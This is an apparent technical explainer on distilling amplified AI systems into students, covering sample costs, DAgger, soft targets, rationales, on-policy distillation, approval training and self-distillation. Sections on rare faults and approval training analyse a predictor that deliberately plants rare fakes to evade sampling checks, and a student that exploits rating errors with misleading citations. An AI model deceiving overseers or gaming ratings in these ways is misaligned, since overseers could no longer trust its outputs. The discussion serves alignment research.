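In the 2018 experiment, networks that learned from the true answers needed tens of millions of examples. The program that split the questions had to provide far fewer examples. Christiano and colleagues called it 6,000 times for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powers, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. Union find and shortest path have the most complicated splitting rules.

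Splitting was easy to learn for permutation powers because the questions give the number of steps in binary, so halving it only means dropping the last digit. Twenty, or 10100, becomes ten, or 1010. If the dropped digit is a 1, the rule adds one more lookup. The network that imitated the program had to learn this rule and copy the returned number into the next question, and it never needed to see the whole table. The student, however, had to learn to give the result of twenty lookups in a table it had never seen, and its examples showed only the final number.

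Christiano and colleagues expect splitting a task to be easier to learn, in general, than doing it, since dividing up a task with help is easier than doing it without help. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples than theirs did, because predicting what a person would ask next might require a good language model. Such models now exist, and Anthropic's lead agent already splits research questions, so learning to split questions probably takes fewer examples now. Learning H's value judgments about transit systems would still take examples from H.

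The student still needed just as many answers. If a person took a minute for each call, the 24,000 calls for shortest path would take 400 hours, but 20 million answers would take about 170 years of full-time work. The imitating network therefore had to replace the program and produce most of the answers. Christiano and colleagues kept retraining that network because the student's subanswers changed as the student improved. They also asked many questions about each table, so the student could process the table once and reuse the result for every question and subquestion. This made training about ten times faster.

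On one view, part of amplification's benefit is that it supplies more training data. A model could in principle learn some skills by imitating a person for long enough, but a person's answers are expensive. Developers can spend their budget on better training answers or on more of them, and alternating between the two may be cheaper than relying on either alone. For each task, amplification turned at most 24,000 examples of splitting questions into tens of millions of answers. But the student has little to learn from the amplified system's answers unless they are better than the ones it already gives.

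### Mistakes that build up over a long answer

A student that answers in a single token makes one decision per question. A student that writes out its reasoning or takes many actions has to continue from its own earlier output, so one mistake can put it in a situation that the teacher's examples never covered. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

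J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the student's chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the teacher encounters. The T² appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps after it. With 200 steps and a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each, the student gets 0.2 steps wrong on average if mistakes stay isolated, and about 19 if the first mistake ruins every step after it.

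Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger:

1. Train the student on the teacher's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

If the teacher can always recover from a single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost falls to about uTε, where ε is now the student's error in situations it gets into itself. In one test, the student learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a near-optimal planner, a slow teacher somewhat like a tree search.

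For an amplified system, DAgger could be expensive, since every new question to the teacher may cost another tree. Foster and colleagues found that it is often unnecessary. They analysed students trained to give the highest probability to the teacher's whole sequence of steps, as language models are. If the teacher is deterministic and is one of the functions the student could become, the student's expected shortfall is at most

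8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of complete sequences and R is the highest total score. The length of the sequence doesn't appear. If only the final answer earns a score, a thousand-step solution needs no more examples than a ten-step one, provided that the student uses the same weights at every step and Π is no larger. If every step earns points, R grows with the length, but the number of examples still grows only in proportion to T, not T².

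The proof uses the fact that student and teacher face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same in the student's runs as in the teacher's, and training on whole sequences limits that chance. Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, asking the teacher what it would do in situations the student reaches can't improve on this bound.

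Their experiments partly support this. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the student noticeably worse. On a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, the student's error grew with sequence length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex teacher. Amplification may be more like the bracket task, because each round gives the student a more complex teacher to imitate. The guarantee is also weaker for teachers that act partly at random, as language models usually do. If every step earns points, the number of examples needed in the worst case again grows with T².

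The most doubtful assumption for amplification is that the student could become an exact copy of the teacher, since a student with a fixed number of layers may have no weights that reproduce the teacher exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no exact copy is possible. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities over whole texts, which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they never produce the same text. Even if some possible student is within ε² of the teacher, ordinary next-token training can return one whose distance is about ε² times the number of tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a best possible distance of 0.0001 could become about 0.1.

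Every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case, including those that use the teacher's answers about the student's own text. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length, assuming a standard cryptographic conjecture.

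### Asking about the student's own mistakes

Whether DAgger saves money also depends on whether the teacher's answers are priced by the sequence or by the step. Foster and colleagues count complete sequences. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count individual steps. They prove that asking the teacher about situations the student reaches can then beat plain imitation, provided the teacher can recover from mistakes with little loss and each such question doesn't cost much more than an ordinary example. On several of their simulated robot tasks, which ran for 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labelled steps.

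Counting steps is right for Go because the teacher runs a separate search for every move. Counting sequences fits the transit example better because one tree of calls produces a whole written answer.

Language-model developers have adopted the DAgger approach as on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the later training stages of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. Scoring takes little compute when the teacher is a single model, because it can score every token of a finished text in one pass. An amplified system would first have to gather its subanswers. A model in H's role could then use them to score the student's whole text, so the system would need about one tree per question rather than one per token. A person in H's role couldn't supply a probability for each token.

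Even when scoring takes little compute, the teacher may give poor guidance. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) challenge the idea that such training fails mainly because the student's mistakes take it beyond what the teacher can handle. They found the points where a 4-billion-parameter student disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher, and had the teacher take over from each point eight times.

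| Test | Student finishes | Teacher finishes after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Online shopping | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Science experiments | 18.6% | 27.5% |

When the teacher took over from the student, it did better than the student did from the same points. But when it scored the student's text, it didn't penalize stalling, such as one more unnecessary search. Each delay looked reasonable by itself, and the scores didn't account for the student running out of turns. Zhao and Yu retrained the teacher to score as it did when it could see one of its own successful takeovers. Students of the retrained teacher beat the best of three rival methods by 12.8 points on average, with one training run for each combination of models and test.

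This doesn't rule out compounding mistakes. The teacher finished only 10.2% of the shopping tasks it took over from the student, although it scored 33.5% on shopping tasks it started itself. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the number of turns left differed, but the student had probably left the teacher in a worse position. The repair also took up to 19,200 teacher runs, with eight from each of up to 2,400 takeover points. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) also uses extra teacher computation at selected points, where the teacher writes a short continuation of the student's text. It reports that the teacher generally becomes less uncertain as it continues. Either method would take a lot of computation with an amplified teacher, since each continuation could require many calls.

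### Faults that rarely appear

Good average performance may take few examples, but rare behaviour takes many. If a fault appears once in N answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in m random answers is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ ≈ 1 − e^(−m/N)

If a fault occurs once in N answers on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in N answers is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3N. A tester would therefore need about three million answers to have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million fault. Likewise, if H refuses to approve a certain kind of dangerous design once in a million questions, there is only a 1% chance that a student's 10,000 training answers include a refusal. Random testing is even less reliable for faults that appear only in situations the tests don't cover.

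Yudkowsky applies this arithmetic to a student that hides its faults on purpose. In one version of the scheme he had discussed with Christiano, developers train a million AI systems to predict what a person would write, hoping at least one predicts honestly. They then compare the predictions with samples from real people and discard the predictors that do badly.

Yudkowsky imagines an amplified system that sends a quadrillion messages, of which a billion are places where a well-chosen fake could corrupt the result. A bad predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to a fake at each of those places, which would produce about a thousand fakes. To do this, it has to lower the probability of the genuine messages by only 0.0001%. Each genuine sample therefore multiplies its odds against an honest predictor by 0.999999, and the number of samples needed to reduce those odds by a factor of K is about

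n ≈ 1,000,000 × ln K

A million samples reduce a bad predictor's odds by a factor of e, about 2.7, and seven million reduce them by a factor of about a thousand. Among a million predictors, some bad ones could gain a thousandfold advantage by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the number to 14 million. Each sample is a person thinking for a day, so 14 million would take about 56,000 years of full-time work. He thought, though he wasn't sure, that each bad predictor might need its own 14 million samples.

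Christiano answered that his best guess was O(1) samples per bad predictor "under plausible assumptions", which he did not list. O(1) means a fixed number that doesn't grow as the fakes become rarer. He called the problem mathematically tricky but not very scary compared with the others. He had also become pessimistic about using a large set of predictors at all, partly because a million might not be enough, and now preferred methods for verifying a model or understanding its internals.

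Yudkowsky's count follows if the only evidence is a random sample of what people write and the bad predictor spreads its fakes thinly. Better statistics can't help much, because each sample contains almost no information about the fakes. Christiano's number requires a different kind of evidence. If developers could find a message that is possible according to one predictor but almost impossible according to the honest ones, they could ask the person whether they would ever send it. One answer might be enough to expose the predictor. But the developers would have to find that message among an enormous number of possibilities, and the person would have to recognise it as a fake. A subtle corruption might look like something they could have written.

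DAgger is also risky here because the student's behaviour determines which questions the teacher gets. Yudkowsky would not let an untrusted superintelligence choose the questions it uses to learn about people, so the system would have to learn from examples people had already produced. This restriction rules out the methods that could save the most samples.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how much slowdown a developer could accept. Christiano said that needing a million people wouldn't rule out the approach, but that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it. Yudkowsky thought clearing even 100 trustworthy people was a huge demand, and wanted a slowdown closer to 20 to 1 than a million to 1.

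## Training on final answers, subanswers, rationales or probabilities

Each tree of calls takes a lot of computation, so developers have good reason to extract more from it than a final answer. Suppose H has to decide which of two transit designs costs less over 30 years, and can answer "A", "B" or "too close to call". H asks four assistants what each design will cost to build and to run. They answer $2.0 billion and $50 million a year for A, and $1.4 billion and $90 million a year for B. The totals are $3.5 billion and $4.1 billion, so H answers A. The estimates vary from run to run, and ten runs of the tree might give A seven times, B twice and "too close to call" once. Developers could train a student on this tree in several ways:

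| Label | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Final answer | Question → A |
| Probabilities | Question → A 70%, B 20%, too close to call 10% |
| Subanswers, as separate examples | What will A cost to build? → $2.0 billion (and three more like it) |
| Subanswers, in sequence | Question → the four subquestions with their answers, then A |
| Rationale | Question → "A costs $0.6 billion more to build but saves $1.2 billion in running costs" |
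| Scores for the student's own text | Question and the student's draft → the teacher's probability for each token |
| Approval | Question and the student's answer → one rating, such as 8 out of 10 |

### Probabilities

A *soft target* is the teacher's whole set of probabilities over the possible answers, which replaces a single chosen answer as the label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the standard recipe. A network computes a score zᵢ for each answer i, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

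qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. If a teacher's scores for the three transit answers are 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are:

| Temperature | A | B | Too close to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The ranking never changes, but at higher temperatures the unlikely answers carry enough weight to affect training. Hinton and colleagues train the student at the same temperature, then set it back to 1 for use. The loss is

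(1 − w) × T² × [−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ] + w × [−log q꜀]

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and q꜀ is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The factor T² is there because the training signal from soft targets shrinks as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small w. In amplification nobody has the correct answers, so w is zero.

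On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it also trained on the probabilities the large network gave to each digit (its "soft targets"). When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected its tendency to treat 3s as unlikely. They tuned that correction on the test itself. The smaller network had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

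"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a speech recogniser whose teacher was somewhat like an amplified system, because it averaged the predictions of ten networks. The average classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for one network. A single network trained on the average reached 60.8%, which is 86% of the gain.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain part of the benefit as a reduction in noise. Suppose the right probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student currently gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Its loss is 0.693 if the label is A, 1.204 if it is B and 1.609 if it is "too close to call". With one sampled answer as the label, the measured loss jumps between these values. With the soft target it is always

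0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887

which is also the average over sampled answers. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this is a direct consequence of the law of total variance. The variance of the loss is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question, and soft targets remove the part within questions. It also objects that a less noisy loss doesn't by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues do prove an upper bound on the student's error that tightens as the variance falls, but an upper bound can't show that the error itself falls.

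The benefit also depends on how close the teacher's probabilities are to the true ones. Menon and colleagues show that more training questions reduce the noise but not this gap. They trained image classifiers of 8 to 56 layers as teachers for an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities and produced the best student. An amplified system that is usually right but overconfident could similarly provide worse soft targets than a less accurate one.

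A single network already computes probabilities when it answers, so soft targets require almost no extra computation from the teacher. They are harder to get from a tree of calls. The developers could use the probabilities from the last call, but these reflect only the uncertainty that remains once the subanswers are fixed. A model given the totals $3.5 billion and $4.1 billion will assign A a probability close to 1, even though other runs of the tree give B.

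The alternative is to run the tree several times per question and use the shares. If B is the variance between questions, W is the average variance within a question, and the developers can afford R runs with m runs per question, the variance of the measured loss is

(mB + W) / R

This is smallest when m is 1. Developers with plenty of questions should therefore use each run on a new question. Repeated runs on the same question make sense when good questions are scarce or when developers want to take a vote, which can replace the teacher's answer with a better one.

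### Subanswers

Some tasks are practically impossible to learn from final answers alone. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a version of the even-or-odd problem in which the student doesn't know which bits matter. Each input is a string of 32 random bits, and the label gives only whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions is even or odd. There are about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions. A guess with 15 of the positions right agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Training therefore has almost no signal to follow until it finds the whole set.

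Intermediate labels make the search much smaller. Wies and colleagues also gave the student the even-or-odd answer for each pair of relevant positions, then for each group of four, then eight, then all 16. Each of the eight bottom labels depends on two of the 32 bits, so there are only 496 possible pairs to consider. Each higher label depends on two labels earlier in the sequence. A transformer the size of BERT, an older language model, learned the task easily with these labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

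They also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn certain tasks from final answers alone, but a simple recurrent network can learn them efficiently if it also sees the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. If an amplified system saves its subanswers, students trained on them could therefore learn tasks that no student could learn efficiently from the final answers alone.

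The negative half of the proof, on the even-or-odd task, covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step, and other researchers have shown that the usual kind of training can learn such tasks from specially chosen starting weights. The number of intermediate labels also grows with the size of the question, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a handful would be enough. The most important limit for a fast student is that their model still writes out subanswers and reads them back when it is used. The theorem shows that a student can learn a procedure from subanswers, but not that it can carry out the procedure in one pass. Developers who want direct answers would have to remove the steps afterwards, as Deng and colleagues did with long multiplication.

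Amplification gets some of this benefit without putting subanswers in the sequence, because its students also train on the subquestions themselves. In the even-or-odd task, a student that had learned to answer for the first eight relevant positions and for the last eight would only need to combine the two results. It might still fail if it computed them too late in the network to combine them, as with two-fact questions.

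*Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (2022) also includes the subquestions in the training text. In its Socratic method, a large model is given a few problems split into subquestions and solutions, then writes the same kind of breakdown for each training problem. An amplified system produces subquestions and solutions as it works, so its developers would only have to save them. The student would then learn how H splits questions as well as the answers. But it would also learn to follow H's steps, whereas a student trained only on final answers could find a shorter route.

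### Rationales

A student model can learn from explanations without having to write them when deployed. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains the student on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing a rationale, using rationales from a large model. Once it is trained, developers prompt it for the answer alone. On one benchmark, a T5 model with 770 million parameters trained this way on 80% of the data beat PaLM, a model 700 times its size. The same T5 trained on labels alone struggled to match PaLM even with all the data.

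The student was trained on the task, while PaLM, now an old model, had only a few examples in its prompt, so the student's lead reflects specialised training as well as rationales. The comparison between the two T5 models is better evidence for rationales, since only one of them was trained with them.

Rationales probably help because the student uses the same layers to write them as to answer directly. A student trained to write about running costs has to represent them somewhere in its layers, and its direct answers can then use that representation. Rationales can help the student find a computation that fits within one pass, but they add no layers, so they can't make a longer one fit. They seem most useful for tasks where a short procedure exists but training on answers would take too many examples to find it.

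The tree has an advantage over a single model as a source of rationales. A single model may explain its answer with reasoning it didn't use. H works out the answer by reading the subanswers, so a rationale built from them is at least a partial record of how the tree reached its answer, though it leaves out whatever H thought but didn't write down.

### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) mixed the student's own text with fixed examples and varied the share of each. For T5 students of 77 to 800 million parameters, training entirely on their own text improved summaries 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, translations 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times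 as much.

Distillation can leave most of the gap between student and teacher. On two broad test suites, a teacher with 3 billion parameters led the student by 17 and 10 points before distillation, and on-policy training improved the student's accuracy by only about 1 and 2 points.

The KL divergence that measures fidelity is also called the *forward KL*. On-policy distillation can instead use the *reverse KL*, which swaps the two models:

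reverse KL = Σⱼ pₛ(j) log [pₛ(j) / pₜ(j)]

The two favour different students when no student can match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49.5% probability to a northern train route, 49.5% to a southern one, and 1% to a route through a lake. One student gives each route a third. Another gives 98% to the northern route and 1% to each of the others.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
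| A third on each route | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% on the northern route | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to answers the teacher often gives, so it favours the student that recommends the lake a third of the time. Reverse KL penalises a student for giving answers the teacher rarely gives, so it favours the student that always picks the same good route. Agarwal and colleagues found that which one works better depends on the task. Reverse KL seems safer for a student too small to match an amplified system, but it could remove a minority view that H wanted to keep.

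Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses reverse KL and shows with an example how the teacher scores the student's words. A small Qwen model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. A much larger teacher penalised the words where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text. A student that answers directly in one token has no earlier text that could contain a mistake, so on-policy training changes little except the choice of KL.

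When students write out their reasoning, distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 developers used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise a student's score on a mathematics contest from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, excluding the teacher's training. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and its reverse KL fell almost to zero.

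That is close to a perfect match, but the conditions were unusually good because the student had the same architecture and initial weights as its teacher. Stanton and colleagues' students also copied their teachers almost perfectly when they started close enough to them. An amplified teacher makes several model calls before it scores anything, so its student starts much further away.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. An amplified system should be compatible with its student because it consists mostly of copies of the student's predecessor. Whether it offers anything new depends on how it splits up tasks. Debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B apparently added very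 little on easy arithmetic.

The scorer's access to the subanswers could also teach the student, which doesn't receive them, to state totals it has no basis for. The subanswers already give the scorer the $3.5 billion total, so it might assign a higher probability to a draft that states the total at once than to one that works it out. No experiment on amplified systems has tested this.

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", because text with a low KL is always text the teacher would consider likely. But in the lab's version, each token's score ignores everything that comes later. This is consistent with the behavior of Zhao and Yu's agents, which took one reasonable-looking step after another without making progress until they ran out of turns. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures, also calls token-by-token scoring brittle on long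 tasks. Such scoring works better for habits that show in every sentence. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning with no loss of performance and no reward for correct answers.

### Approval in place of imitation

In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), another writer's summary of his work, Christiano said that "Maximizing the overseer's approval is my preferred approach to distillation". The student in this method doesn't imitate the overseer. The overseer is the human, H, together with AI assistants, because Christiano expected that a person alone wouldn't understand what the AI was doing.

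The two objectives are

- imitation: maximise the average of log π(y_T | x)
- approval: maximise the average of r(x, y), where y is the student's own answer

Here x is the question, π is the student, y_T is the amplified system's answer, and r is the amplified system's rating of the student's answer.

A student trained for approval doesn't have to give the tree's answer, only one that the tree rates highly. It can do better than the tree's own answers if the tree is better at judging answers than at proposing them. For example, the tree might never propose a third transit design but could correctly rate it above A and B. A small student can also choose answers within its abilities, as a chess network without search may do better with a quiet move than with a sacrifice it can't follow up.

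This advantage disappears when checking is as hard as answering. To check that twenty lookups from 5 lead to 9, the tree has to do about twenty lookups. Ratings also don't add layers to the student, so a student with too few layers for the task still can't do it.

A rating also contains much less information than a set of soft targets. "2 out of 10" means the answer was poor, but it doesn't show where the mistake was or what a better answer would be. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a student gets a roughly fixed amount of information per attempt from a reward at the end, but an amount that grows with the length of the text when each token is scored. Students trained for approval may therefore need many more attempts, and rating each one could require a new tree.

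The larger risk is that the student learns to exploit mistakes in the ratings. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and each rating is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The answer with the highest rating will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, and training for approval pushes the student towards that answer. A student trained to imitate the tree copies its mistakes about as often as the tree makes them, but its training doesn't reward finding more.

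In the transit example, the assistants might confirm that a rail project cited by the student exists, but not that it resembles the proposed design. The student could then get high ratings by citing impressive but irrelevant projects. The student wouldn't have to intend any deception, because training would reinforce any misleading citations the assistants failed to catch.

Christiano's defence is informed oversight by an overseer stronger than the student. The 2020 summary describes a condition for this called *ascription universality*, which requires the overseer's beliefs to be at least as good as those of any system that uses sufficiently less computation. There is some hope that a tree of calls meets this condition, because it does much more computation per answer than a one-pass student. But the student's weights also contain the results of a long training run, so the student may have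 learned patterns that the tree cannot work out when it rates an answer.

Developers can also combine the two objectives. Agarwal and colleagues maximised

(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher

for a student that wrote summaries of news articles. The reward came from a large classifier that judged whether a summary was consistent with its article. The student was a twelfth of its teacher's size, yet its summaries became more consistent than the teacher's. A larger α brought the summaries closer to the human-written ones but made the gain in consistency smaller. The measure of consistency was apparently the same classifier that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may have come from exploiting it. With an amplified system as teacher and judge, α would limit how far the student could move from the tree's own answers in pursuit of a higher rating, whether those answers were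 better than the tree's or only looked better.

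## Self-distillation and repeated rounds

If a model has ability X, amplification raises it to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* uses these terms to explain that a round helps only if a is larger than d. The method can therefore make progress even if every round of distillation loses some ability. If a stayed at 10 points and d at 4, ten rounds would add 60 points, though both numbers will probably change as the model improves.

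### Where the loop stops

Suppose ability is the percentage of test questions a model gets right. Amplification corrects 30% of the model's wrong answers, and the student then loses a fixed share ε of its teacher's right ones. After one round the model scores

X′ = (1 − ε) × [X + 0.3 × (100 − X)]

The table follows two loops that both start from a model scoring 50%.

| Round | Amplified system, ε = 5% | Student, ε = 5% | Amplified system, ε = 20% | Student, ε = 20% |
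|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Limit | 89.6 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 54.5 |

The first loop improves by 35 points. The second stops improving almost immediately, even though its first amplified system was 15 points better than the model inside it.

Each limit is a *fixed point*, a level of ability that another round leaves unchanged because a has fallen to equal d. The amplified system is still better than the student at that point, by 4.5 points in one loop and 13.6 in the other. The limit therefore depends on the loss in each round, not on the starting point. A model that began at 90% would drop towards 85.1% if the developers kept running rounds with a 5% loss.

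With no distillation loss, the loop would have a different fixed point, which Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with help from copies of that person, each of whom has the same help, and so on without end. Adding another level of assistants changes nothing, so a is zero. In a real loop, distillation losses stop progress earlier, when a has shrunk to d. These losses may also grow as the loop advances, because harder questions can need more dependent steps than the student's layers can carry out.

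### Students that beat teachers of the same size

The loss d can also be negative. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a fresh network of the same design on the first one's outputs for the same images. The second network usually made fewer mistakes than the first. They then used it to teach a third, and so on. This is self-distillation without amplification, so a is zero and any improvement comes from the distillation step.

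The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 test photographs that each generation got wrong. The two numbers in each name describe the network's size and shape.

| Network | First teacher | 1st student | 2nd student | 3rd student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
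| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | – |

Most of the gain came in the first generation or two, and results from later generations were inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the largest networks of both designs did slightly worse than their teachers.

Furlanello and colleagues also tried language models, using small recurrent networks now far out of date. Those students improved only when they trained on the true next words as well as the teacher's outputs. Furlanello and colleagues suggest the reason is that the image teachers generally classified all their training images correctly, while the language teachers were far from fitting their training text. An image teacher that makes no mistakes on the training set passes the true labels on to its student. Nobody has the true answers for an amplified system's training questions, so its outputs can't be assumed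 to be correct in the same way.

### Why self-distillation helps, and when it starts to hurt

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gain as *regularisation*, which means holding a model back from fitting the noise in its data. They study curve fitting, where the fitted curve is a sum of simple patterns. Each fit multiplies the contribution of pattern k by

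λₖ / (λₖ + c)

where λₖ is large for patterns that the method fits easily, and c sets the strength of the regularisation. If c is 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 keeps 91% of its contribution after one fit, and a pattern with λ = 0.1 keeps 50%. When the next model trains on the first one's predictions, the same shrinkage applies again. After three fits the two patterns keep 75% and 12.5%, and after ten they keep 39% and 0.1%. (In the full analysis c also changes from round to round.)

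If the weak patterns are mostly noise, losing them helps. But the strong ones shrink too, and eventually the model fits too little of the data. Mobahi and colleagues show that the process ends with a model that predicts zero everywhere. In their example with eleven noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. In their image classifiers, test accuracy rose and then declined over more than ten rounds of self-distillation.

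Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about repeated rounds because they allow the student to keep using the true labels. Each new training target is

ξ × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (true label)

and ξ can differ between rounds and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They study linear regression, where the *excess risk* is the part of the error that comes from estimating the coefficients badly. With well-chosen values of ξ, another round never makes the excess risk worse, since the developer can always choose values that reproduce an earlier result.

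For some problems, r rounds of self-distillation reduce the excess risk to γ²/n, where n is the number of examples, γ² is the variance of the label noise, and r is the number of independent directions in the input data. On the same problems, the excess risk of ordinary regularised regression is at least 0.98 × rγ²/n, or nearly r times as high. The excess risk after one round is at least (0.99/512) × rγ²/n. The proven gain over one round therefore also grows in proportion to r, but the theorem guarantees an advantage only when r is above about 517.

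The large gains in the theorem require the true relationship to lie along a single direction of the data, and the data to vary by a different amount in every direction. If the data varies equally in all directions, no number of rounds beats ordinary regularised regression. Pareek and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error that holds for any number of rounds. In tests on three real datasets, two rounds cut the error by 47.2% on one, helped on another and gave no improvement on the third.

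The best settings for the dataset with the 47.2% reduction used ξ = −16.2 in the last round. The training target was therefore 17.2 times the true label minus 16.2 times the teacher's prediction, which pushes the student away from its teacher. Developers can't do this in amplification because they have no true labels. They must use ξ = 1, the case Mobahi and colleagues studied, where too many rounds make the student worse.

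### Learning what another network noticed

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give a different explanation. They observe that a car can be recognised from its headlights, wheels or windows. In their simplest example, each class has two such features, and 80% of the images show both while 20% show only one. A network quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which one. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images. The network memorises the other 10% without learning the second feature, so it misclassifies similar test images.

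A group of networks with different starting weights will together learn both cat features, and a student can learn both from the group. Some car pictures contain a faint trace of a cat feature, perhaps because a headlight looks like an eye. A group that has learned both features gives "cat" a small probability whichever one appears, so the student has to learn both to reproduce those probabilities.

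Self-distillation does this on a smaller scale. The student learns one feature from its own random start and is trained to learn its teacher's as well. For data of this kind and a simple two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li prove an error of about 0.5μ for a single network, at most 0.26μ after self-distillation and at most 0.01μ after learning from a group, where μ depends on the data. A rough count gives nearly the same figure for self-distillation. Half the time the student's own feature is the same as its teacher's, so the student still lacks the other one, and the expected error is half of 0.5μ, or 0.25μ.

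Their experiments on CIFAR-100 provide measured values of a and d. The amplified system is the average of ten networks, and the student is a single network trained on that average.

| | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10, a wider network |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.38% | 81.51% |
| Average of ten | 81.13% | 84.69% |
| Student of the average | 79.03% | 83.81% |
| Gain a | 4.75 | 3.18 |
| Loss d | 2.10 | 0.88 |
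| Gain from averaging ten students | 1.41 | 1.12 |

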